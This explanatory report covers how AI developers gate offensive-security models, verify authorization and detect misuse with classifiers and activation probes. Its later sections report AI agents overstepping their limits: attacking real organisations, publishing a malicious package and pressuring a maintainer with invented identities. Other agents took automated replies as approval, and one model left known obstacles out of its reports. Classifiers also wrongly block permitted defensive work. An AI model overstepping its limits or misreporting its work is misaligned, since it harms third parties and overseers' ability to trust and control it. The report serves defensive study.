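In September, the model name that OpenAI gave programmers for *Daybreak Blue* stood for GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model that anyone could use, with adjusted safeguards. The name for *Daybreak Red* stood for GPT-5.6-Cyber, which had further training. OpenAI's test of advanced offensive requests had already shown that adjusting safeguards achieves little when the model itself has learned to refuse. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% of the requests on that test, which put it between Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber, and security researchers had complained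 to OpenAI about its persistent refusals.

One of OpenAI's published examples shows the effect of the extra training. The request was for a program that bypasses the prompts protecting a Mac's password store and reads the browser's cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in to websites. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, but GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, as did Sol both with and without filters. Someone who copies another person's cookies may be able to take over their accounts, so the request comes close to the credential theft that OpenAI still blocked in May, even for its most trusted users.

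Anthropic mostly uses the first method. It offers approved users the same Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models at every tier but adjusts the safeguards for each. This can be enough when the filters do most of the blocking. For example, on the benchmark already mentioned, Opus 5.5 had no blocks with Red Team settings.

Filters are easier to adjust than a separate permissive model. A developer can loosen them for one kind of task, tighten them again the same day, and apply the same setup to a new model without training a second version. A permissive model needs separate training and evaluation with each generation, and customers have to migrate when the developer retires it. A failure of the controls around it is also more serious, because little in the model itself would then hold an intruder back. OpenAI acknowledges that reduced safeguards add risk from misaligned behaviour as well as from misuse.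 OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes measures to address this, which include training the model to stay within the limits that researchers set, extra monitoring, and restrictions on requests that could severely harm essential services.

### Stolen accounts

Someone who steals a verified account inherits the trust its owner earned. Login rules are the main control for this, and OpenAI's are strict for individuals. Existing Blue users had until 1 October 2026 to register a physical security key, a small device that uses a stored secret to prove it is present at login. A passkey on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting OpenAI Daybreak* specifies a key whose secret cannot leave the device, so a thief cannot copy it from another machine.

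The account settings that Daybreak requires also disable login codes sent by email or text message, as well as passwords. A user who loses every key can start recovery with a saved recovery code but must then wait 48 hours, which presumably gives the real owner time to notice a theft. A user who has also lost the recovery codes may lose the account permanently.

Organisations usually connect software to the model, so they also have API keys to protect. Under Anthropic's seven-day limit, a leaked key stops working within a week, but a capable attacker could do serious harm in that time. The December rule for Defense Access removes that week. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI by default accepts API requests only from network addresses it has approved, so a thief with the key would also need a way into the customer's network.

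### Insiders and data retention

None of this stops an employee with a valid login from attacking someone. Anthropic's controls for insiders are the background checks, the caps on users, and a rule that organisations may give upper-tier access only to members of the team named in the application. It also advises organisations to keep each tier in its own workspace or role, so that a developer who needs Defense Access doesn't get Red Team Access by accident.

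These controls vary in strength. Anthropic's console can check whether a workspace has turned off its API keys, and it keeps the tier inactive until they are off. For background checks, Anthropic relies on the organisation's own attestation.

Once an insider has access, the developer's main chance of catching them is by checking its records. Anthropic therefore requires everyone in the programme to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers, so that automated systems and staff can look for misuse. This has a drawback for honest users, because if the hospital's tester pastes in her test results, Anthropic holds a record of an unpatched weakness in a hospital.

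Some customers already have a zero data retention agreement for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models, which means Anthropic keeps none of their data. They can extend it to internal work under the programme. Anthropic also plans to offer Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible organisations store the records in cloud systems they control. OpenAI likewise does not include zero data retention with Daybreak by default. Customers that have it and want to use GPT-6 Cyber must set up OpenAI's Private Safety Processing.

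Cloud platforms complicate verification. OpenAI warned in April that it may see less of the user, the setting and the purpose when a request arrives through another company's service. It nevertheless put both Daybreak levels on Amazon's cloud in August (*Daybreak models are now available on AWS*, 2026). Anthropic limits its programme on the same platform, Amazon Bedrock, to organisations with a retention exemption, because Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated safety flags.

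### Resale and work for customers

An approved company could resell its access to people nobody has checked. OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers to resell access, relay other people's requests or build the relaxed models into products. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

Security firms nevertheless exist to serve customers, and many hospitals have no tester of their own, so both developers have opened supervised routes. Anthropic accepts applications for two of them:

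- In a managed service, the firm's staff use Claude and review the results. The customer receives a finished report or repair and never prompts the model or sees its raw output.
- In a constrained product, customers use a defensive tool that runs the model in the background for a fixed purpose. Anthropic allows this only at the Defense tier and only with data retention on.

Anthropic must approve each service or product separately and can remove a firm that serves customers without approval. It does not yet accept applications for products in which customers can prompt the model. OpenAI runs a partner programme for outside customers. It announced partnerships with 16 large security vendors in August, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services*. Ticong (2026) reported in *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak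 Cyber Models* that approved providers can use Daybreak in managed services.

Fixed outputs, such as patches or alerts, make reselling access less attractive because they are of little use to an attacker. But they don't prevent an approved tester from pasting a stranger's request into the model. Only monitoring would detect that, and only if the request looked out of place.

### Losing access

Anthropic may review, narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI withdraws approval from individual Blue users who disable the required login settings. They then have to fix the settings, prove their identity again and wait for a new review.

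Users can lose access through no fault of their own. OpenAI found a technical error in its verification process and removed the affected individual Blue accounts. It apologised and invited the owners to reapply, but did not promise to restore the accounts. When verification fails, its support staff cannot overrule the decision or explain the checks behind it. A defender who loses access to the model during an incident has little recourse, which is a reason for hospitals not to build an emergency plan around a single programme.

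### Who should get access

In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI argues for broad access on the grounds that defenders have limited time to use advanced AI before strong offensive capabilities become widely available. The more defenders who get the tools in that time, it argues, the more flaws they can repair. In April, OpenAI proposed granting access by clear, objective criteria such as identity checks instead of hand-picking defenders, and automating more of the decision over time.

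OpenAI has been less open in practice than in principle. AppSec Santa noted that by the end of April OpenAI was restricting GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders, after criticising Anthropic for restricting Mythos. Reviewers also consider an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", a subjective criterion that probably favours large organisations. However, OpenAI had said from the start that models trained to be more permissive would need tighter limits.

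In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic defended staged access on the grounds that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release of Mythos's security skills. It therefore began with organisations whose software many others depend on, and planned to add more infrastructure providers and open-source maintainers.

Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Because it surveyed only some partners, Anthropic thinks the true total is at least five times higher. These figures come from the company itself. They show that a chosen group found many vulnerabilities, but not whether a wider group would have found more or whether some of its members would have misused the model.

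The two programmes have since become similar. Both let individuals into a lower level after an identity check and reserve the upper levels for organisations. The main difference now is that Anthropic lets a verified individual use its newest models for defensive tasks, while OpenAI relaxes the safeguards on its newest models only for Red.

Independent developers object that gates of this kind favour those already established. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts that restricting the model gives defenders a head start, but argues that it protects companies that can pay for compliance. The open-source projects those companies depend on lack such budgets, and their maintainers have to deal with whatever the tools find.

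The complaint is only partly right about the lower levels. An open-source maintainer can apply for Defense Access on an ordinary paid plan, and Blue asks individuals for a paid plan and a security key rather than a corporate contract. The complaint is stronger for the higher levels, because a skilled researcher who works alone can't apply for Red Team Access or Daybreak Red, while a firm with the right accreditation can. Anthropic accepts small firms with one recent CVE credit, but a new firm with none of the listed credentials has to wait a year.

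Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source projects scan and repair their software, and OpenAI backs a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with few resources. This funding helps with some of these difficulties, but it doesn't provide independent researchers with the credentials for the upper levels.

Max Justicz runs the technology side of a robotics start-up and looks for security flaws as a hobby. Through Daybreak Blue, he used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a severe flaw that could have let attackers take control of servers running Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. The model took two hours, and the maintainers patched the flaw after he reported it. A programme restricted to large security teams would have excluded him. But he told Fernholz, in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*,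 that he had joined by uploading a photo of his driving licence. Fernholz suggests that limits on access may be sensible because attackers could try to join too. Justicz also thought that OpenAI had recently made Blue worse at finding vulnerabilities, though he gave no measurements.

The licence let OpenAI identify Justicz and hold him responsible, but it did not show what he would do with the flaw. A thief who wanted the hospital's records could pass the same check if he were willing to give his real name, so access at this level has to stay limited enough to contain the damage if a reviewer approves the wrong person.

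## Requiring authorization for each target and enforcing its limits

Once a developer has approved the hospital, it knows who the tester is and whom she works for, but nothing about the staging server. Only someone who controls a machine can give permission to test it, and the tester needs that permission for each machine, however thoroughly she has proved her identity. OpenAI likewise says that approval under its own programme doesn't authorize activity on systems that the customer neither owns nor has explicit permission to test. The tester would be breaking in if she tried the portal flaw on a neighbouring hospital's website, even to warn its staff.

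### Acting without permission and exceeding it

OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy prohibits dual-use work done "without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". A stranger who attacks the hospital acts without authorization. The tester would exceed her authorization if she moved from the staging server to the live portal, continued into a third week, or used a method that the head of IT had ruled out.

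Computer-misuse law makes the same distinction. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who access a computer without authorization and people who exceed the access they have. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, access is unauthorized if the person neither controls access to the program or data nor has consent from someone who does. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, names the American act and the EU's directive on attacks against information systems as legal background to OpenAI's policy.

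OpenAI's rule is broader than the American statute in at least one respect. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who looked up a licence plate in exchange for money had not exceeded authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database and only his purpose was improper. OpenAI also forbids malicious intent, so a customer can break its policy while staying within the access that a system's owner has granted.

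The contract terms in OpenAI's *Mohon Trusted Access for Cyber*, a Malay-language version of the application form, define abuse differently. They list activities such as credential theft, evasion and lateral movement (going from one compromised machine to the next), but exempt authorized security testing, provided it doesn't enable real-world harm or target live systems without authorization. Both definitions give the same answer for the staging server. A professional tester whose client has asked for lateral movement would have to rely on the exemption.

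The British wording also raises the question of who can consent. The head of IT can consent to testing on a server that the hospital runs itself. But her signature may not be enough if the portal's maker hosts the staging copy, or if the hospital rents space on a machine shared with other customers.

### Evidence of permission

The evidence a service could request to confirm the tester's permission varies widely in strength. The table lists the types of evidence from weakest to strongest.

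| Evidence | What it proves | How it can be false or out of date |
|---|---|---|
| A typed claim | That the user typed it | Anyone can type it |
| An uploaded letter | That a document exists with a named owner, system and dates | The sender forged it, the signer had no authority, or the owner has since withdrawn permission |
| Proof of control over a domain or cloud account | That the user could change the domain's records or administer the account when the check took place | A thief stole the administrator's login, or the hospital has since moved the server |
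| A signed, machine-readable scope | That the holder of a particular key approved these hosts, methods and dates, and that nobody has altered them | A thief stole the key, the signer had no authority, or the list no longer matches the network |

Requiring users to type a claim of authorization doesn't stop those who are willing to lie. In 2025, the operators of GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, posed as employees of legitimate security firms doing defensive tests. Stating authorization doesn't reliably help honest users either, since researchers have found that it was associated with more refusals.

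An authorization letter contains details that someone can check by calling the hospital, on a number that doesn't come from the letter, and asking for the person who signed it. Without that call, the letter proves no more than a typed claim, because any language model can draft a convincing one.

Proof of control is harder to fake. The service gives the user a random string and asks her to place it in the domain's public records, which only someone who manages the domain can do. Companies that issue website certificates use the same method. But controlling a domain doesn't prove that the user owns the machine it points to, and an administrator who can edit the records may not have her employer's consent to attack anything. Many legitimate testers would also fail the check, such as researchers in a public bug bounty, who have permission to test a company's website but don't control it.

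In a signed scope, the owner lists the test's limits in a form that software can read and adds a digital signature. A program between the model and the network can then check every action against the list during the test, when an agent may take hundreds of steps that no human reads. However, the signature authorizes the test only if the signer has authority over the listed systems. A careful service would therefore combine the two strongest kinds of evidence by accepting a signature only from someone who had proved control of those systems.

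### What the services check

The published rules of the two largest programmes mostly require customers to confirm that they have permission. An in-house red team confirms this when it applies to Anthropic, before it has planned most of its tests, and Anthropic doesn't ask for the approvals. A small testing firm can submit a redacted statement of work, which shows that a client hired it in the past year but nothing about its next client. Bug bounty hunters may work under their own approval if they follow the bounty's rules, but Anthropic's instructions don't mention any check by Anthropic of their targets against those rules.

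Anthropic does make one technical check of control. Applicants who reach Claude through a cloud provider run a command that proves they administer the cloud account, and they can link up to ten Google Cloud projects or Amazon accounts. Anthropic uses the links to decide where to apply the relaxed safeguards. If the hospital's staging server were in a linked account, the link would also be fairly good evidence that the applicant controls the server, but Anthropic doesn't describe using it that way.

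OpenAI ties approval for Daybreak Blue to a person or service, a workspace or project, a model and a product, but not to a target. In *Cybersecurity checks*, a page of its developer documentation, the company states that its access programme "doesn't configure your tools, environment, or engagement scope". The list of approved network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber controls where requests to the model come from, not which machines the model's output reaches.

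The contract attached to the OpenAI form covers what the checks leave out. The customer guarantees that its application is accurate, agrees to report any material change, and takes responsibility for everything that happens under its approved credentials. If someone uses those credentials in breach of the terms and a third party claims damages, the customer must compensate OpenAI, and the usual caps on the customer's liability don't apply. A hospital with lawyers and a budget has good reason to take these terms seriously, but a thief who applied through a shell company or stole the hospital's login doesn't.

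The developers have practical reasons for not checking each target themselves. Testing firms promise their clients secrecy, the list of targets often changes during a job, and a developer that collected every customer's list would hold a catalogue of systems with suspected weaknesses. Someone else therefore has to check the target, usually the customer's own staff.

### A scope record for the staging server

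Professional testers already agree on limits with the owner before a job starts and record them in a document called the rules of engagement. The hospital could turn the written permission from its head of IT into a similar record.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | The hospital; the head of IT signs |
| Hosts | portal-staging.hospital.example, at one fixed address |
| Excluded by name | The live portal, and the login and mail servers that both copies use |
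| Methods | Reading the version and settings; one demonstration of the published flaw that prints a fixed phrase; no copying of records, no attempt to overload the server |
| Approval | The head of IT approves the demonstration before it runs |
| Dates | 7 to 20 December 2026 |
| Stop conditions | A patient record that looks real; a reply from any machine not listed; a crash |
| Contact | The head of IT by telephone, or her deputy |

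The exclusions matter because a staging copy is rarely completely separate from the live system. If it sends appointment reminders through the hospital's real mail server, an otherwise harmless test could email real patients.

On 9 December, the tester asks an agent whether the staging portal runs the affected version and whether the risky setting is on. The host, method and date all match the authorization, so the checking software lets the agent connect.

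She then repeats the request from the original example, asking for code that shows whether the flaw can be exploited there. The record permits this only with approval, so the software holds the command until the head of IT has seen it, along with the address it will reach, and agreed. The agent then runs the demonstration and the server prints the phrase, which shows that the flaw is exploitable.

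The tester now wants to know whether real patients are exposed, and asks the agent to repeat the demonstration on the live portal. The portal has the same owner and software, and probably the same flaw, but it isn't on the list of authorized targets, so the checking software blocks the command. It does so even though her identity is verified and she has a good reason for asking. The head of IT can sign an amendment to add the portal after arranging cover for an outage.

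In her last request, on 21 December, the tester asks to repeat the demonstration on the staging server to check that the hospital's patch worked. None of her other requests would help the hospital more at so little risk, but the software blocks this one because permission expired the day before. For the tester, this is effectively a wrongful refusal. A new end date and a signature would fix it in a few minutes. If the software instead made an exception because the request seemed sensible, it would again be guessing at intentions from text.

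Software can check hosts and dates exactly if it checks the address a connection actually reaches, since someone can point a hostname at a different machine. Limits on methods are harder to enforce because a classifier or a person must judge whether a long command only reads settings or also changes one, and either can get it wrong. A good authorization record therefore puts as much of the limit as possible into the host list and the dates.

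### Agents that exceeded their scope

Several incidents and tests in 2026 show why it isn't enough to paste such a record into the agent's instructions and trust the agent to follow them, even though this would be the simplest way to apply the record.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organisations' systems. Each model was working on a capture-the-flag exercise with a fictional target. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but an outside testing partner's misconfiguration had left the connection open. In a later assessment, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, which it found after its first search had missed some of the transcripts. It also noted that none of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

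The models went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target in its reasoning as a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because its systems were reachable and its name matched the fictional one. The model almost never tested that assumption. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the transcript with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so a clear statement of scope would probably have helped this model.

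It might have done little to stop Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make that evidence clearer, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but continued to attack. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A third, internal model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but carried on in most of Anthropic's re-runs from the same point.

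In July, Anthropic described these cases as closer to operational failures than to model failures. It has since withdrawn that view and now attributes them partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. In a simulated exercise that could not be solved within the stated scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well a simulation predicts behaviour on real networks.

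The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran one exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, across nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

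This time, the agents were deliberately given internet access so that they could download tools. OpenAI adds that the prompt identified the networks in scope and several systems that were out of scope. But AISI had not told the agents to leave the rest of the internet alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the limits. That explains only part of the behaviour, since agents also went outside the limits in runs where they had everything they needed.

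AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra in a pure simulation with the model's classifiers switched off, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). A supply-chain attack means tampering with software to reach the people who install it. Astra completed one in 29.2% of its runs and Sol in 6.3%, while GPT-5.5 never did. AISI then changed the prompt to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet. AISI considers the main limitation of the result to be that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

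OpenAI, by contrast, reports in Astra's system card that the model stays within its authorized scope better than Sol does. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post on a security company's blog, quotes OpenAI as finding that Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Socket objects that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the less flattering outside tests, although the system card describes them. Both results may be accurate. A model could stay on a named target when it can finish the task and still look elsewhere when it gets stuck. The score would then depend largely on how hard the task was. Either way, a 0% result on one test does not justify leaving an agent unsupervised on another.

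Smaller breaches are common. AISI sets a scope and rules for its hacking exercises, and The Decoder reports that all of the five models tested broke them, in between 7.8% of runs (Claude Mythos Preview) and 14.1% (GPT-5.4). Many of these breaches were shortcuts inside a simulation and could not have hurt anyone.

In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the new model's system card, where OpenAI rates it as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. The replacement is therefore probably not much better than the model that AISI tested.

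Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that had their safeguards removed and were instructed to attack something. Ordinary users of Claude or ChatGPT rarely create those conditions, but the hospital's tester would create similar ones, because she needs a permissive model and is asking it to exploit a server.

### Enforcement at the tools

An agent acts through tool calls, which are requests for other software to run a command, open a file or connect to a machine, and that software can reject them. OpenAI advises customers whose agents can take sensitive security actions to compare each tool call with the approved scope before it runs, and to block any outside it. It also recommends limits on files and network traffic that work independently of this review, so that a mistake in one doesn't disable the other.

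The network limit is the simplest to build. A firewall outside the agent's machine allows connections to the staging server's address and drops everything else. The attack the tester requested on the live portal would then fail even if the agent ignored its instructions and the scope checker misread the command. The staging server needs a firewall too. If it can reach the live patient database, an agent that takes control of the server could too, without breaking the rule about its own connections.

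People also have to check that the barrier exists. Everyone involved in Anthropic's four incidents believed the test environment was offline. Anthropic now requires outside partners to verify isolation before every evaluation and to keep security tests offline by default, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026). Anthropic also reviewed its own recent tests and found several misconfigurations that models had exploited, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere. For a basic check, the hospital can try to open an outside website from the agent's machine before the test starts.

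Blocking the internet is inconvenient because agents often need to download tools. AISI accepted the risk of allowing access with earlier models and admits it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. It now requires a justification each time it grants access, and is building finer controls that let an agent reach only what the exercise needs. The hospital could copy the tools onto the agent's machine in advance and leave the connection closed.

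Some actions are within scope but risky enough to need a person's approval, like the demonstration on the staging server. OpenAI recommends pausing ambiguous and high-risk steps for that approval. Such pauses can fail. In AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security reports that the model sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. The checking software should therefore verify approval, for example through the head of IT's confirmation on a page that the agent cannot open. Neither a sentence in the conversation nor silence should count as approval.

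Pauses also take up attention. If the head of IT has to approve forty routine commands in an afternoon, she will stop reading them and may miss one that matters. The scope record helps because it lets the software approve routine commands on its own.

When the reviewer or the checking software is unavailable, OpenAI advises customers to "fail closed" by blocking the action until review resumes. An overnight test may then stop until someone arrives at work, a delay that matters little for a staging server.

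Logs let the hospital check afterwards what the agent did. The software that carries out the tool calls should write them, because an agent's own summary may leave things out, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.2 Astra. Someone also has to watch the test as it runs. AISI's agents misbehaved between 25 and 28 July, but AISI noticed only when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving its systems. It then stopped all runs within an hour. AISI is now adding monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen, and Anthropic has built a classifier that blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person.

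Reviewers of either kind should judge the action by the record and give little weight to the agent's explanation. Anthropic re-tested its monitors on the three incidents from its July report, and its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that examined the models' reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated and real harm as impossible. A comparison of addresses doesn't depend on the model's reasoning, and the package index to which Mythos 5 uploaded its software wasn't part of the exercise.

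Neither developer builds these controls around the hospital's server. OpenAI leaves them to the customer, and Anthropic's attested limits on outgoing traffic apply only to tiers above Defense Access, the tier that suits the hospital best. The tester could therefore receive a more permissive model within days and connect it to an agent with open internet access without breaking any published entry rule. Before she connects it, the hospital should have the firewall in place, with exceptions only for the addresses in the scope record.

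## Detecting harmful requests while the model runs

The model's developer has to detect misuse from the tester's prompts, the model's reasoning and answers, and the commands an agent issues. It often has to do this within seconds, in traffic where almost every request is harmless. It does not see the hospital's firewall or scope record, which limit what the hospital's agent can reach.

### One request through the layers

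If the tester has no approval under any access programme and asks GPT-6 Astra for code to test whether the portal flaw can be exploited on the staging server, her request would go through the checks described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

A fast classifier first checks only whether the message relates to cybersecurity or to biological and chemical risks, the two areas that OpenAI guards most closely. A match sends the conversation to a slower monitor instead of blocking it, because a student's homework on firewalls would match too.

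OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse disallowed requests and to avoid risky actions in simulated agent tasks. If Astra starts to write the code, OpenAI checks the output as it appears. In higher-risk uses, additional classifiers monitor the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing each piece of text. When the activations indicate that harmful content may be coming, the system stops sending text to the user and runs a separate check. It then blocks the answer or lets the text continue, in which case the tester might notice only a pause.

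The slower monitor, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, compares the response with a list of threats and blocks it if it falls into a high-risk class. For users without trusted access, those classes include chained exploits and large-scale searches for vulnerabilities. A single test of a published flaw fits neither class, but a request for one would probably still fail. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits with standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue settings. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 5% and 90%. In late November, OpenAI had still not given Blue customers these settings for Astra. Blue adjusts Sol's safeguards without retraining the model, so the detectors probably cause most of the failures under standard safeguards. For the more advanced offensive requests described earlier, most refusals came from Sol's own training.

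Anthropic screens Claude Opus 5 traffic in two stages. A probe, a simple detector that reads the model's activations, checks all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The system combines both results to decide whether to block the conversation.

The model refuses most harmful requests on its own, but not enough to do without the detectors. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that Claude Opus 5.5 refused 81.0% of harmful coding requests when it ran without the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products. The test ran 61 requests, such as requests to write malware, ten times each. If a classifier missed 1% of harmful requests (an invented figure) and its errors were independent of the model's, about one harmful request in 500 would get past both.

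The model and the classifier probably make related errors, though, because a disguised request that fools the model may also fool the classifier. For biological risks, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same prompts.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so comparing them shows how much detectors can add. *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release*, a blog post from the cloud-storage company Box, cites Anthropic's results for the Firefox test described earlier. With its classifiers on, Fable 5 succeeded in none of the trials, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5.

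### How the detectors reach a decision

A text classifier works from the words alone. Its developer labels examples of allowed and forbidden text and trains a small model to score new text for each category. Anthropic started with harmful security exchanges and added variations that imitate the jailbreaks it worries about most. It then tested the classifiers with automated attackers and added their attacks to the training data. A text classifier can learn superficial patterns from such data, such as treating the word "exploit" as a warning sign even in a request for a patch.

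A probe starts from the main model's activations. At a given layer, these form a long list of numbers, *h*. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number into that range. To find the weights, the developer runs the model on labelled examples and looks for the weighted combination of activations that best separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones. A probe can sometimes detect a disguised harmful request because the model has to infer the user's intent before it can help, and its activations may reflect that intent even when the wording doesn't. The weights fit only one model, so OpenAI retrains and retunes its activation classifiers for each new one.

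A reasoning monitor is a language model that reads the exchange and works through a written policy before giving a verdict. OpenAI trained its safety reasoner for this task and compares it to gpt-oss-safeguard, a model it published for classifying content under user-supplied rules. Such a monitor could consider that the tester named a staging server and asked for a harmless effect. A false claim could also mislead it, since it reads the same unverified text as the main model.

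| | Text classifier | Activation probe | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reads | The words of a prompt or answer | The main model's internal numbers | The exchange and a policy, and sometimes the model's reasoning and actions |
| Cost | One run of a small model for each check | Very little, since the main model has already done the computing | Highest, since a second language model has to read and write |
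| Delay | Short | Almost none | Long enough that the developer must hold back the answer or let work continue during the check |
| Context | Often one message or a recent stretch | Whatever the main model has in view | Up to the whole session, at rising cost |
| New main model | Usually needs only testing | Needs retraining | Usually needs only testing |

These differences explain why both companies run a detector that uses little compute before one that uses more. The first can err toward flagging too much because the second then clears most of the false alarms.

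OpenAI's public account summarises an internal Safeguards Report but omits some details because they might help attackers. This is reasonable, since someone who knew exactly what a detector flags could rewrite a request until it passed. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the detector flags the right requests.

### The threshold and the safety margin

The developer sets a threshold score above which the system blocks a request. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nearly all harmful requests score above 0.7 out of 1, but some score lower because the attacker worded them carefully. To catch more of these, the developer sets the threshold at 0.4 instead of 0.7. The range between the two is the safety margin, and most requests in it are harmless. If the tester's exploit request scores 0.9, the system blocks it with or without the margin, but if a colleague's question about suspicious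 logins scores 0.5, the system blocks it only because of the margin.

Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The underlying model could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people, so missing a harmful request would have been more serious than before. Anthropic accepted that the wider margin would cause many harmless security requests to fail so that it could offer the model's other abilities to the public.

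The margin also limits what a weak jailbreak can achieve. A trick that makes a request look slightly safer may get it past the threshold, but the tasks this unblocks are mostly harmless. An attacker has to lower the score much further to reach the seriously harmful ones. Anthropic argues that the bypasses reported by the end of June had unblocked only requests in the margin or the ambiguous ones just beyond it. Its diagrams of the margin have no scale, so they do not show how much wider it became.

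Anthropic said that the classifiers interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions with Fable 5. When they did, an older model answered instead. Box points out that security teams' sessions are not representative. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told the trade publication CSO that routine incident response, detection and basic forensics had set off the classifiers in his early tests. Anthropic classes incident response as benign, so the classifiers were blocking work that its own policy allows. Lee's account is one expert's first impression, but it is consistent with classifiers that have a wide margin.

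A better detector can reduce wrongful blocks without moving the threshold. In July, Anthropic reported that the classifiers for Opus 5 caught nearly as many harmful examples as Fable 5's and blocked far less defensive coding. thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5* that classifiers triggered 42% of the time for Fable 5 on FrontierBench, a benchmark of general ability, but only 5% for Opus 5 and never for GPT-5.6 Sol. He thinks the improvement is well worth the small loss of coverage and asks why Anthropic couldn't apply it to Fable. However, part of the change came from Anthropic's decision to let Opus 5 users search source code for vulnerabilities. A classifier that no longer blocks a common task will trigger less often, even if it is no better at telling attackers from defenders.

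### Why most blocks can be wrong

Even an accurate classifier can be wrong most of the times it blocks a request, because harmful requests are rare. In this invented example, 1,000 out of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and the classifier catches 99% of those. The columns compare two possible rates of wrongly flagging harmless requests.

| | 5% wrongly flagged | 0.5% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
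| Harmful requests blocked | 990 | 990 |
| Harmful requests missed | 10 | 10 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 49,950 | 4,995 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | About 2% | About 17% |

In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags, then:

correct share of blocks = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

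When *p* is tiny, *f* affects the share of correct blocks far more than *c* does, because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones. Raising the catch rate in the first column from 99% to 100% would stop ten more harmful requests but leave the share of correct blocks at about 2%. Cutting wrongful flags to a tenth would raise that share more than eightfold.

The threshold may still be right even if the share is only 2%. Stopping one attack on a hospital may justify fifty wrongful blocks, particularly if honest users can get help another way. But the developer can't treat a single block as evidence against a user, and its staff can't read 50,940 flagged conversations.

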